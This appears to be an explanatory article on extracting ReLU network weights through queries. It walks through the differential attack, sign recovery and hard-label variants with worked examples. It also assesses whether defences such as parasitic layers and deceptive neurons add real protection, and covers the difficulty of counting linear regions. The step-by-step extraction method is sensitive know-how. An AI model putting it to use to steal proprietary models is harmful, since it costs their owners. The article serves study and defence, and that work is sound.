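# Counting critical points as a measure of how hard a neural network is to extract

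## Critical points, linear regions and extraction attacks

Model extraction means reconstructing a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and reading its outputs, without access to its internals. Companies often let people query a trained neural network but keep its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) hidden, because the data collection and training needed to produce them are expensive. An attacker may simply want to own a copy. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) adds a second motive, reconnaissance, in which the attacker uses the copy to prepare other attacks on the original, such as inputs that fool it.

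ReLU networks are a common family of neural networks, and attackers can recover their weights almost exactly by finding critical points, the inputs at which the network's output bends. Whether a network with more critical points is harder to extract depends on what the attack does with each one and on what exactly one counts.

### Neurons, hyperplanes and regions

A fully connected ReLU network is a stack of layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant, the bias, to get a total t. It then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, t), which outputs t if t is positive and zero otherwise. The final layer has no ReLU. A neuron is active on an input when its total is positive and inactive when its total is negative. A critical point of the neuron is an input at which the total is exactly zero.

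Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three neurons in its first layer, with these totals:

- A: x₁
- B: x₂
- C: 2x₁ + x₂ − 2

Every input can then be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper. The critical points of A fill the vertical axis, those of B fill the horizontal axis, and those of C fill the line through (1, 0) and (0, 2). With three inputs each line would be a plane, and with more it would be a hyperplane, a flat set with one dimension fewer than the input space. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls all the critical points of one neuron its critical set; the more usual name is its critical hyperplane.

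The three lines are in general position, meaning that no two are parallel and no point lies on all three. They cut the sheet into seven pieces: a triangle, three pieces that share a side with it, and three that touch it only at a corner. Within a piece no neuron switches, so each ReLU either passes its total on or blocks it, and the whole network reduces to a linear function plus a constant. Such a piece is called a linear region. Three on/off neurons allow eight combinations, but the one with only C active never occurs here.

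*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) gives the general formula. If m hyperplanes lie in general position in n dimensions, the number of regions is the sum of the binomial coefficients "m choose i" for i from 0 to n. Three lines in general position in the plane, for example, form 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) notes that no other arrangement of m hyperplanes yields more.

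Neurons in deeper layers have bent hyperplanes. Suppose a second-layer neuron D adds the outputs of A and B, gives C a weight of zero and subtracts 3, so its total is ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 3. Its critical points follow the line x₂ = 3 from the left to the vertical axis, then run diagonally to (3, 0) on the horizontal axis, then go straight down. They turn exactly where A or B switches, because D receives a different linear function on each side. They cross C's line without turning only because C has zero weight. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that in almost all networks a neuron's hyperplane bends exactly where it meets the hyperplane of a neuron in an earlier layer, provided each neuron's switch changes the network's linear function.

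That proviso can fail. If D were the entire second layer, the network would output a constant wherever D is inactive, so the output would not bend along the lines of A, B and C there. Hanin and Rolnick therefore distinguish activation regions, in which no neuron switches, from linear regions in the strict sense, in which the output has no bend. They show that the numbers of the two kinds of region are generically very close, and most of the extraction literature ignores the difference. "Linear region" here means a region in which no neuron switches.

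### The differential attack

Most later work builds on the attack in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020). The attack treats the network as a cipher and its weights as the secret key, and borrows from differential cryptanalysis the idea of comparing the outputs for pairs of slightly different inputs. The attacker knows the architecture (the number of layers and neurons), can submit any input, and receives the exact numerical output of a network that computes in 64-bit arithmetic. Later attacks drop some of these assumptions. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recovers the layer widths during the attack, and other attacks, described below, need only the predicted class.

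Leave D out for the moment and let the network's output be

f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 3·ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 2).

The attacker picks a random line through the input space and measures the slope of the output at various points along it. On the line x₂ = 1, for example, the slope is 0 up to x₁ = 0, then 1 up to x₁ = 0.5, then −5. If the slopes at the two ends of an interval differ, some neuron must have switched in between, and the attacker halves the interval and tries again. Carlini and colleagues shorten this search by extending the straight pieces from both ends until they meet, then querying the network at that point. If the output matches the predicted value, the bend is almost certainly there. If it doesn't, more than one neuron has switched and the halving continues.

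On each side of neuron C's critical point, x* = (0.5, 1), the attacker estimates the gradient (the slope in each input direction) from small differences in output. The gradient is (1, 1) on one side and (−5, −2) on the other, a change of (−6, −3). Neurons A and B do not switch at x*, so their contributions are the same on both sides and cancel in the difference.

The algebra is the same for any first-layer neuron. Write w for its weights, b for its bias and v for its effect on the output through the layers above. Close to a critical point x* at which no other neuron switches,

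f(x) = L(x) + v·ReLU(w·x + b),

where L is linear and collects everything else. The gradient is that of L on the inactive side and that of L plus v·w on the active side, so the difference is v·w up to sign. Nobody outside knows v, but division removes it:

(v·w₂) / (v·w₁) = w₂ / w₁.

In the example this is −3 / −6 = 1/2, the true ratio of C's weights. The bias follows from w·x* + b = 0. With weights scaled to (1, 1/2), the bias is −(0.5 + 0.5) = −1. The attacker now has weights (1, 1/2) and bias −1, where the true values are (2, 1) and −2. The recovered values are the neuron's signature, which is its parameters up to one unknown multiplier.

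In practice the attacker can measure the bend with three queries per direction. For a small step ε in direction Δ,

[f(x* + εΔ) + f(x* − εΔ) − 2f(x*)] / ε = v·|w·Δ|.

This yields −6 along x₁ and −3 along x₂. The absolute value hides whether the two weights have the same sign, so Carlini and colleagues also step along the diagonal. This gives −9, the sum of the other two values, so the signs agree. If they differed, the result would be −3. The step must be short enough that no other neuron switches within it.

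**Discarding deeper neurons.** In a network with several hidden layers, the attacker cannot tell from a slope change which layer it came from. The attacker therefore runs the same recovery at every critical point and looks for results that repeat. C's line is straight, so every critical point on it leads to the same ratio, 1/2. D's hyperplane is bent, and the recovered direction is (0, 1) at (−1, 3), (1, 1) at (1, 2) and (1, 0) at (3, −1). In a network of realistic size, a deeper neuron has so many differently tilted pieces that its results look random and rarely match. Because some can still match, the usual remedy, described by Shen and colleagues, is to group the matching results and, knowing how many neurons the layer has, keep that many of the largest groups. Rolnick and Körding tested for straightness more directly, by fitting a hyperplane around the critical point and then checking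 far away whether the network still bent along it.

**Recovering the sign.** A positive multiplier is harmless, since doubling a neuron's weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights changes no output. But a negative multiplier swaps the neuron's active and inactive sides. The attacker can't determine the sign from the bend alone, because ReLU(t) and ReLU(−t) differ only by t, which is linear and has no bend. If the layer has no more neurons than inputs, the attacker can usually nudge one neuron up or down while holding the rest still. The nudge that leaves the output unchanged is toward the inactive side. This method fails in the example, which has three neurons and only two inputs, so the attacker must try all eight sign combinations to find the only one consistent with the outputs. With n neurons there are 2ⁿ combinations.

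Once the signs are known, the attacker can compute the first layer's outputs for any input and treat the second layer as the new first one. The attacker can no longer move one coordinate at a time, so they have to probe in random directions and solve a system of linear equations. Near any given critical point, around half of the previous layer's neurons are typically inactive, and the attacker can't recover the weights on their connections from that point. The attacker therefore needs several critical points for each deeper neuron. Each point gives part of the neuron's signature, and the attacker fits the parts together where they overlap. The last layer has no ReLU, so recovering it takes only ordinary linear algebra.

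### What "hard to extract" can mean

An extraction attack requires queries, computing time and numerical precision. One of these requirements can increase without the others, so it matters which one a count of critical points is meant to predict.

Sign recovery is the clearest case of extraction becoming easier while the number of hyperplanes stays the same. In the general form of the 2020 attack, it needed a modest number of queries, but searching all 2ⁿ sign combinations for a layer of n neurons took exponential time. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) removed the search. Its method changes the input so as to move one neuron a lot and the others little, compares the effect in the two opposite directions, and takes a vote over many critical points. On a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, where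 the older method faced 2²⁵⁶ combinations per layer, finding all the signs took about half an hour on a 256-core computer.

However, they took the signatures as given. In *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024) combined signature recovery with sign recovery and found that signature recovery now took most of the time. In their larger models, sign recovery took as little as 0.002% of the total time. Running some of the routines in 32-bit instead of 64-bit arithmetic made the attack up to 6.6 times faster, so an attacker can also trade precision for speed.

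Limited precision can also stop an attack outright. Carlini and colleagues found that finite differences gave first-layer weights to about twenty bits, an error of roughly one in a million. By the second layer the error had grown to one in ten thousand, which could be enough to make the third layer unrecoverable. They reduced the error by locating the critical points of already recovered neurons again, more precisely. This cut the relative error from about 2⁻¹⁵ to 2⁻³⁵ but required extra queries. If the network itself computes at low precision, there may be no finer detail to measure. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) lists 16-bit arithmetic, size and architecture as reasons these attacks do not carry over to its convolutional networks. Rounding the outputs causes a similar problem, but Wu and colleagues describe an adaptive attack that handles it by measuring slopes over longer intervals.

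All of this assumes the raw-output setting, in which the attacker sees the network's exact outputs. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, list five kinds of answer a service might return, from the raw numbers down to only the name of the most likely class. This last kind, the hard-label setting, hides almost every critical point. If the network answers "dog" on both sides of a critical point, the attacker sees no change. The attacker can still find the decision boundary, where the answer changes from one class to another, and this boundary changes direction where it meets a critical hyperplane. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, built an attack on these intersection points, which they call dual points. An attacker may therefore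 find many usable critical points in a network through one interface and very few through another.

The differential attack aims at functionally equivalent extraction, which means producing a copy that gives the same output as the original on every input. It cannot recover the exact weights, because reordering or rescaling the neurons of a layer leaves the outputs unchanged. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish this goal from the looser goals of fidelity (agreeing with the original on typical inputs) and accuracy (doing its task equally well). An attacker can pursue either of these by training a new network on the original's outputs. This does not involve finding critical points, so the number of critical hyperplanes does not directly affect how hard it is. The resulting copy is inexact, however. Foerster and colleagues cite a study in which the best copy reached only 93.4% fidelity, even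 though the attacker had the full training data and training settings. The claim that critical points make a network hard to extract therefore applies to functionally equivalent extraction, and is little guide to how well the network is protected against imitation.

### What there is to count

Critical points can't literally be counted, because any neuron that switches somewhere in an input space of two or more dimensions has infinitely many. For neuron C, every point on its line is a critical point. People who speak of the number of critical points must therefore mean something else, and there are three candidates. The hyperplane count is the number of neurons that have a critical hyperplane within the inputs considered. The region count is the number of linear regions into which those hyperplanes divide the inputs. The third is the number of crossings along a line, which are the crossings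 that an attacker finds when searching along that line.

The small network is enough to pull them apart:

| | A, B and C | A, B, C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperplane count | 3 | 4 |
| Region count | 7 | 12 |
| Crossings on the line x₂ = 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Crossings on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 | 3 | 5 |

D's hyperplane adds five regions, whereas a fourth straight line could have added at most four. The line x₂ = 1 is parallel to B's hyperplane, so an attacker who follows it will never cross that hyperplane. The line x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 crosses D's hyperplane twice, so it has more crossings than the network has neurons with hyperplanes.

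The phrase "within the inputs considered" also matters, because restricting the inputs can lower the counts. If both inputs are limited to values between 0.1 and 0.9, only C still has a critical point, so the network with four neurons has one hyperplane and two regions. In the 2020 attack, the attacker may submit any input.

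## The argument that more hyperplanes make extraction harder

The differential attack recovers each neuron from its critical hyperplane, so a defender might hope to slow it down by adding hyperplanes the network doesn't need. The attacker would find critical points on these too, and would then have to work out which to discard. *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chabanne, Despiegel and Guiga, 2020) is the clearest published version of this idea. It describes inserting small "parasitic" networks between the layers of the protected network. A parasitic network passes its input on almost unchanged, so the protected network keeps its accuracy. But every ReLU inside it can have a critical hyperplane, and Chabanne and colleagues reason that adding such hyperplanes makes extraction more complex.

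### How a parasitic network works

The parasites are convolutional networks. Each neuron in a convolutional layer takes its inputs from a small window of the previous layer, and all the neurons in one channel apply the same set of weights, called a filter, to their own windows. Chabanne and colleagues chose convolutional networks because earlier research had found that they learn to copy their input very easily, sometimes from a single training image.

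The parasite in Chabanne and colleagues' experiments takes the outputs of 256 neurons from one layer of the target network and arranges them in a 16 by 16 square. The square passes through four convolutional layers with 5 by 5 filters. The first three layers have two channels each and the last has one, so the output is another 16 by 16 square, which replaces the original 256 values. They trained their parasites on 10,000 random inputs, separately from the target. An owner could therefore train a stock of parasites in advance and insert one or more into a finished network without retraining it.

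If two neurons had the same hyperplane, the second would add nothing for the attacker to find. Chabanne and colleagues argue that this almost never happens. Two neurons in the same channel of a parasite's first layer have different windows, so at least one value feeds the first neuron and not the second. If the filter weight for that value isn't zero, changing only that value at a critical point of the second neuron changes the first neuron's total but leaves the second's at zero, so the two hyperplanes can't be identical.

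For neurons in consecutive layers, Chabanne and colleagues pick an input at which the earlier neuron is critical and the later neuron's window contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros. The later neuron's total is then one filter weight plus the bias, which is zero only if the weight equals minus the bias. The two hyperplanes can coincide only if this holds for every weight in the filter except the one attached to the earlier neuron. Both arguments assume that any desired set of values in the target's first layer can be produced by some input, which requires that layer to have no more neurons than inputs. For deeper layers, they say only that a coincidence is very unlikely.

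### Hyperplanes that add nothing

A hyperplane can be distinct from all the others and still not hinder an attacker. In the small example network, neuron C outputs c = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 2), which is never negative. A parasite could copy c by computing ReLU(c + 100) − 100. This adds a neuron, but its total never drops below 100, so it never switches and has no critical points. Chabanne and colleagues point out that a trained parasite can do much the same. It can use large biases to push every value into the range where ReLU changes nothing, then subtract them in its last layer. Any critical points then lie far from the inputs that matter.

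They also raise the possibility that a new hyperplane lies very close to an old one and almost parallel to it. Suppose the new neuron's total is 2x₁ + x₂ − 2.0001. An attacker whose measuring step spans both lines sees only one bend. Both neurons contribute a change in the direction (2, 1), so the attacker gets the same ratio of weights as before and never learns that there are two neurons.

To avoid both outcomes, Chabanne and colleagues train the parasite to output its input plus noise, which is a fixed set of random offsets, usually with a standard deviation of 0.2. Since a parasite could imitate a fixed offset by adjusting its biases, they either remove the biases or keep their overall size below 0.05. The filters then have to produce the offsets from the input values, which tilts the new hyperplanes relative to the old ones. In the example network, a new neuron that subtracts A's output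 from C's has critical points along the line x₁ + x₂ = 2 wherever A and C are both active, and this line isn't parallel to any of the original three. Some of the parasites also use batch normalization, which rescales the values in each layer to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that more totals fall on either side of zero.

These measures make useful hyperplanes more likely but don't guarantee them. For instance, if a parasite receives the outputs of an earlier ReLU, which are never negative, a filter with no bias and only positive weights can't produce a negative total. Chabanne and colleagues did not report how many of the added neurons switched between active and inactive on realistic inputs.

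### The experiment

They tested the parasites on LeNet, a small convolutional network trained to recognise the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. The test used adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them, and did not include an attempt to extract the network. They altered 200 MNIST images with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts each pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the network's error. For each image, they started with a shift of 0.05 and raised it in steps of 0.05 until the original network misclassified the image. They then gave the altered images to the protected network and counted how many it classified correctly.

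The original network had an accuracy of 98.78%, or 99.11% with batch normalization. The last row of the table comes from the version of the paper published in 2021.

| Parasites | Configurations | Adversarial examples that stopped working | Accuracy with parasites |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, on 256 neurons of the second convolutional layer | 12 | 12% to 39% | 96.64% to 99.24% |
| Two or three, around the same layer | 12 | 25.5% to 43% | 98.89% to 99.19% |
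| One, on the whole first layer | 12 | 9% to 52% | 93.33% to 99.18% |

The loss in accuracy was usually small. Ten of the twelve networks in the first row stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the original accuracy, although one lost about 2.5 points.

The share of adversarial examples that stop working is only a proxy for how hard extraction is. In the 2021 version, Chabanne and colleagues leave running attacks such as the 2020 differential attack to future work. They justify the proxy by arguing that adversarial examples depend on how the hyperplanes divide the input space, so if the examples change, the division must have changed too. This doesn't follow, because the hyperplanes depend only on the weights of the hidden layers. Changing only the final layer's weights would move the decision boundary, and with it the adversarial examples, without moving any hyperplane. The examples in this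 experiment were also easy to disturb, because the search stopped at the first shift that worked, which tends to leave an image not far past the boundary.

Their own results suggest that the proxy responds to something other than the number of hyperplanes. All twelve networks in the first row contained a parasite with the same number of ReLUs, yet the share ranged from 12% to 39%. On the whole first layer, with no biases or batch normalization in the parasite, raising the noise from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the share from 16.5% to 52% without adding any neurons, while accuracy fell from 99.18% to 93.33%. The share seems to mostly reflect how strongly the parasite disturbs the values that pass through it.

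### What an attacker would do with a parasite

The argument assumes that the attacker has to separate the parasite's hyperplanes from the real ones. But if the parasite stays the same from one query to the next, it is part of the function that the service computes. An attacker who wants a functionally equivalent copy has no reason to remove it, and can recover its layers in turn like any others. Making the extra bends very faint doesn't help either, because a copy that lacks a bend too small to measure will usually be accurate enough, and the attacker can find any bend large enough to matter in the usual way. Once the attacker has the whole network, they could even delete the parasite, since a block of layers that nearly copies its input should be easy to recognise.

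Any attack on a deep network also has to filter critical points by layer. For layers they have already recovered, Carlini and colleagues calculate where the critical points must lie and leave them out of the search, which takes no extra queries. For the remaining layers, they look for critical points that give matching results. They estimate that the attacker needs well over N log N critical points to have at least two for each of the network's N neurons, if a random search is equally likely to hit any neuron.

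The size of the parasite gives an idea of what it adds. Each channel has 16 × 16 = 256 neurons, so the four layers have

256 × (2 + 2 + 2 + 1) = 1,792 neurons,

and add at most that many hyperplanes. This assumes padding, meaning extra values around the edge of the square that keep its size constant. Without padding, each 5 by 5 filter would trim four rows and four columns, and after four layers nothing would remain of the square. The number of weights is much smaller. A layer needs one 5 by 5 grid of weights for each pair of input and output channels, which makes

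25 × (1×2 + 2×2 + 2×2 + 2×1) = 300 weights,

plus at most seven biases.

If the target had 1,792 neurons, adding one parasite would double N and increase N log N by a factor of about 2.2. Roughly doubling the number of critical points would take 1,792 extra hyperplanes, whereas one extra key bit in a well-designed cipher doubles the work of trying every key. An attacker who recognises the convolution might only need to recover seven filters instead of 1,792 separate neurons, because the neurons in a channel share their weights.

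The rest of the attacker's work also grows roughly by addition. The attacker recovers one layer at a time, so the work on the parasite's four layers is added to the work on the original ones. The sum is only approximate because the attacker may have to retest the remaining critical points at each new layer, but this retesting grows at most in proportion to the number of points times the number of layers.

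Shen and colleagues showed that hiding the extra layers from an attacker is weak protection, at least for fully connected networks. They guess the width of a layer, run part of the attack, and check for patterns that appear only when the guess is right. On a network with 80 inputs, hidden layers of 40 and 20 neurons and one output, the faster of their two methods used 2¹⁹·¹ queries and took 59 seconds. The 2020 attack, which was given the architecture, used 2¹⁹·⁴ queries and took 40 seconds. The faster method doesn't work on networks whose layers widen, as the parasite's first layer does. The other method does work on such networks, and recovered one with 40 inputs and hidden layers of 50 and 60 neurons in about six minutes, using 2²²·⁵ queries. They leave convolutional layers to future work.

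A parasite's width and depth could still make extraction harder, for reasons that have little to do with the number of hyperplanes. Its first layer has 512 neurons but only 256 inputs, so the 2020 attack would have to search 2⁵¹² sign combinations, which would have stopped it in 2020. This is a less serious obstacle now that faster methods of sign recovery exist. It is smaller still if the attacker knows that the layer is convolutional, because all the neurons in a channel then share one unknown sign, and two channels leave only four combinations to try. Depth could make extraction harder because measurement errors grow from layer to layer, and a parasite adds four layers. Nobody seems to have published an extraction attack on a network with parasitic layers, so it is unclear how much these effects matter in practice.

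### Changing the parasite between queries

Chabanne and colleagues also suggest that a server could swap parasites from one query to the next. This is a different kind of defence, because the attacker no longer queries a single function. The attacker measures a bend by adding two answers, subtracting twice a third answer and dividing by the step length ε. If a change of parasite can shift each answer by up to η, the result can be wrong by up to 4η/ε. With shifts of 0.001 and a step of 0.0001, for example, the error can reach 40, while the bend at neuron C has a size of 6 along x₁. A longer step would reduce the error but might cross other hyperplanes. The attacker could also repeat each query many times and average the answers, but this would increase the number of queries.

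The protection here comes from the inconsistency between answers. A server that added random noise to its outputs would cause the same problem for the attacker without any new hyperplanes.

Chabanne and colleagues did not test this variant against query attacks. In the follow-up paper *Parasite* (2022), Chabanne, Danger, Guiga and Kühne used it against an attacker who measures the electromagnetic emissions of the chip running the network. Fixed parasites do not stop such attacks, according to the thesis *Software protections for artificial neural networks*, which covers the same line of work. Changing the parasite at every run hides the exact values that enter the original network, which the attacker needs to work out the weights.

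The 2022 paper simulated the attack on MobileNetV2, an image-recognition network with an accuracy of 71.41%. With one-layer parasites and a noise level of 0.01, the attacker's copy was as accurate as the original. When the noise level was raised to 0.1 with the same parasite depth, the copy's accuracy fell to 12.9%, so the difference came from the noise. This is only indirect evidence, because the attack doesn't search for critical points.

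### Neurons that cancel each other out

A related proposal, *MIMOSANET* (Szentannai, Al-Afandi and Horváth, 2019), shows that a network can gain hyperplanes without becoming any harder to extract. It adds "deceptive neurons", which in the simplest form come in pairs with the same incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights, so their contributions cancel. It also splits real neurons into smaller copies that together have the same effect as the original.

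They were concerned about a thief who already has the weights and alters them slightly to hide where they came from. The additions make the network so sensitive that such changes ruin it. Noise amounting to less than 1% of the weights reduced an MNIST network's accuracy from 98.4% to 10%, no better than guessing among ten digits.

Adding neurons that cancel exactly doesn't make extraction harder for an attacker who only sends queries. If we add two neurons to the network of A, B and C, both with the total x₁ + x₂ − 3, and give them outgoing weights of 5 and −5, the hyperplane count rises from 3 to 5 and the region count from 7 to 11. The two contributions cancel on every input, so the network gives the same answers as before, and an attack that relies on those answers needs exactly as many queries. Splitting C into two half-sized copies raises the hyperplane count by one, but both copies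 switch at the same line, so the attacker still finds one bend there and can replace the pair with a single neuron.

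## How the count is obtained, and why different counts disagree

The hyperplane count can never exceed the number of neurons, but the region count can. For a few dozen neurons, the region count can be anything from one to several billion, depending on how the neurons are arranged, which inputs one considers and which regions one treats as the same.

### One hidden layer

With a single hidden layer all the hyperplanes are flat, so for n neurons on d inputs the general-position formula from the small example gives the number of regions as

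C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d),

where C(n,i) stands for "n choose i". Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, credit the result to the mathematician Thomas Zaslavsky. For 20 neurons on two inputs it gives 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 regions. For 20 neurons on ten inputs the sum runs up to C(20,10) = 184,756 and comes to 616,666.

When there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the sum includes every coefficient and equals 2ⁿ, so every combination of active and inactive neurons occurs in some region. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a layer of 32 neurons that takes these images as input has 2³² = 4,294,967,296 regions. Adding a 33rd neuron would double the number of regions but increase the number of hyperplanes by only 3%, so the difficulty of extraction depends heavily on which of the two the attacker's work grows with.

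### Worst cases in deep networks

Depth allows a few neurons to produce a huge number of regions, even with a single input. The standard example comes from Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*. It repeats one small function, which needs two ReLUs:

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½).

As x goes from 0 to 1, t(x) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so its graph is a single tooth with two linear pieces. In t(t(x)), the inner t(x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, so the outer function produces a complete tooth. It produces another as x goes from ½ to 1. That makes four pieces, and each further layer doubles the number. The weighted sum requires no extra neurons because the next layer's weights can include it.

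With two ReLUs per layer, k layers make 2ᵏ pieces between 0 and 1. Twenty layers, or 40 neurons, make 1,048,576 pieces, while a single layer of 40 neurons on one input makes at most 41. Telgarsky's proof shows that this is because adding two piecewise linear functions gives at most the sum of their numbers of pieces, whereas feeding one into the other can multiply those numbers.

The sawtooth also shows how much the region count can differ from the hyperplane count. Between 0 and 1, the first ReLU in each layer never receives a negative value, so it never switches. All 1,048,575 bends come from the other 20 neurons. The one in the first layer switches once, and the number of switches doubles with each layer, reaching 524,288 in the last. The slope also doubles with each layer, to about a million. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) proves that the sawtooth loses its advantage over shallow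 networks if one measures a network's size by a norm, which penalises steep slopes, instead of by its number of neurons.

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* had already used a similar construction for several inputs. It divides each layer's neurons into groups, one per input, and each group folds its input back and forth like a strip of paper. Whatever pattern of regions the last layer draws on the folded sheet then appears in every cell when the sheet is unfolded. With d inputs and L layers of n neurons (n at least d), the construction gives at least

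⌊n/d⌋^(d(L−1)) × [C(n,0) + … + C(n,d)]

regions, where ⌊n/d⌋ is n/d rounded down. For two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons, this is 16⁴ × 529 = 34,668,544.

Splitting neurons across more layers can raise or lower the maximum, depending on the number of inputs. Serra and colleagues proved that with one input and at least three neurons per layer, the maximum is exactly the product of the layer widths after adding one to each. Splitting a layer of 32 neurons into two layers of 16 therefore raises it from 33 to 17² = 289. But with 784 inputs, the same split lowers the maximum from 4.29 billion to at most 2.45 billion, according to their bounds. The second layer receives only 16 values, and some are zero wherever first-layer neurons are inactive, so its hyperplanes can't cut the input space in as many independent directions.

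### Typical networks

Those figures are for weights chosen to make the count large. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) studied random weights, like those at the start of training. They proved that the average number of regions along a line segment grows in proportion to the number of neurons and the length of the segment, and does not grow exponentially with depth.

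To add many regions along a line, a neuron has to switch many times. For that, its total must rise and fall repeatedly over the same range of values, and its bias must put the switching level inside that range. With random weights of a reasonable size, the total changes at a moderate rate and the bias is not tuned to these swings, so on average each neuron switches only a limited number of times per unit of length.

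In their other 2019 paper, Hanin and Rolnick extended this to d inputs. For N neurons, they bound the average number of regions per unit of volume by (T·N)ᵈ/d!, where T depends on how steep the neurons' totals are and how tightly the biases cluster. Their heuristic for the total over all inputs is Nᵈ/d!, which is roughly the count for a single layer of N neurons. The gap between the possible and the typical is very large for three layers of 32 neurons on two inputs:

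| How one arrives at the number | Regions |
|---|---|
| Every on/off combination of 96 neurons | 2⁹⁶, about 8 × 10²⁸ |
| Folding construction | at least 34,668,544 |
| All 96 neurons in one layer, general position | 4,657 |
| Random initial weights | about 4,608 |

The bound is much weaker for images. If a network has no more neurons than inputs, the bound only limits the average to 2ᴺ per unit of volume, which every ReLU network satisfies anyway.

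The proofs cover training only if the slopes and biases stay well behaved, so Hanin and Rolnick also counted regions during training. They trained networks on MNIST and counted the regions along lines through the origin and a random training image. Each line initially crossed about one region per neuron. The count dipped slightly early in training, then rebounded, and stayed close to its initial level for all 20 passes through the data. They also tried tasks where extra regions should help, such as memorising random labels for 5,000 points in the plane. The 96-neuron network again started with about 4,608 regions, and the count never exceeded a small multiple of that at any learning rate they tried.

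When Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the sawtooth network's weights and biases, most of the pieces vanished. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* argues that such networks are not isolated cases, because any region survives a small enough change to the weights. The two findings are compatible because the change a region survives can be very small when a million pieces share an interval of length one.

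The finding that depth hardly matters holds for wide layers. In *Estimation and Comparison of Linear Regions for ReLU Networks*, Wang (2022) tried different arrangements of ten neurons on seven inputs and counted the regions of 5,000 random networks for each. The first row below comes from the formula, and the rest come from Wang's counts.

| Neurons per layer | Average number of regions |
|---|---|
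| 10 | 968 |
| 8, 2 | 648 |
| 5, 5 | 297 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 109 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 |

Neurons in narrow layers can be permanently inactive. If a neuron receives only two values, neither of them ever negative, there is a one in eight chance that both weights and the bias are negative, in which case it is never active. If this happens to both neurons in a layer, the network outputs a constant. Hanin and Rolnick's bound allows for this effect because its constant depends on the sum of the reciprocals of the layer widths. That sum is 2.5 for five layers of two neurons and about 0.09 for three layers of 32. Training did little to close the gap in Wang's experiments. On a task of separating two spirals, the narrowest networks rose to between 11 and 15 regions, while those with layers of eight and two neurons stayed between about 560 and 650.

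### Counting the regions of a given network

Getting the count for a particular deep network requires finding its regions. Hanin and Rolnick add the neurons one at a time and keep a list of the regions so far. For each new neuron, they compute its total at the corners of every region on the list. If the totals at a region's corners differ in sign, the neuron's hyperplane splits that region in two. In the small example network, the list grows from one region to 2, 4, 7 and then 12 as neurons A, B, C and D are added. This method works well on lines and planes, but with more inputs the list quickly becomes too long.

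Serra and colleagues published the first exact count for trained networks, using a mixed-integer program, which is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each neuron gets a variable z, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if not. The neuron's total is written as h − g, with h and g both at least zero, and two constraints tie these to z:

h ≤ M·z and g ≤ M·(1 − z),

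where M is larger than any total the neuron can reach. If z is 0, h must be zero and the neuron outputs nothing. If z is 1, g must be zero and the neuron passes its total on. A solver then lists every combination of z values that some permitted input produces, and each combination is one region.

They applied this method to MNIST networks with 22 hidden neurons in two layers, with every pixel limited to values between 0 and 1. Even at this size, the median running time was about 200,000 times longer with 14 neurons in the first layer and 8 in the second than with 1 and 21. Wang used a different exact method on a cluster of computers and could barely finish MNIST networks with fewer than 20 neurons.

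Newer methods search differently. *Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs, RNNs, and SNNs* (2026) fixes the neurons' states one after another and drops a partial combination as soon as linear programming shows that no input can produce it. *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) applies a similar tree search to networks with connections that bypass layers, and *Hyperlyve* (2026) runs the enumeration in parallel. Other algorithms start in one region and step across its borders into the neighbouring ones. But any method that lists regions one by one still has to list over four billion of them for the layer of 32 neurons on MNIST images.

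There are also theoretical reasons not to expect a fast general method. Wang proved that deciding whether a network has more than a given number of regions is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast solution. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) shows that, for networks with two hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-hard. If standard assumptions in complexity theory hold, no fast method can even get within an exponential factor of the right number for every such network.

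They also proved that exact counting is hard for a single hidden layer. The formula gives the count at once only when the hyperplanes are in general position, and their hard cases are networks whose hyperplanes all pass through one point. Random weights and biases almost never produce this arrangement, so the count over all inputs is easy to get for a typical one-layer network. It becomes difficult only when the inputs are restricted to a box, because some of the places where hyperplanes cross may lie outside it.

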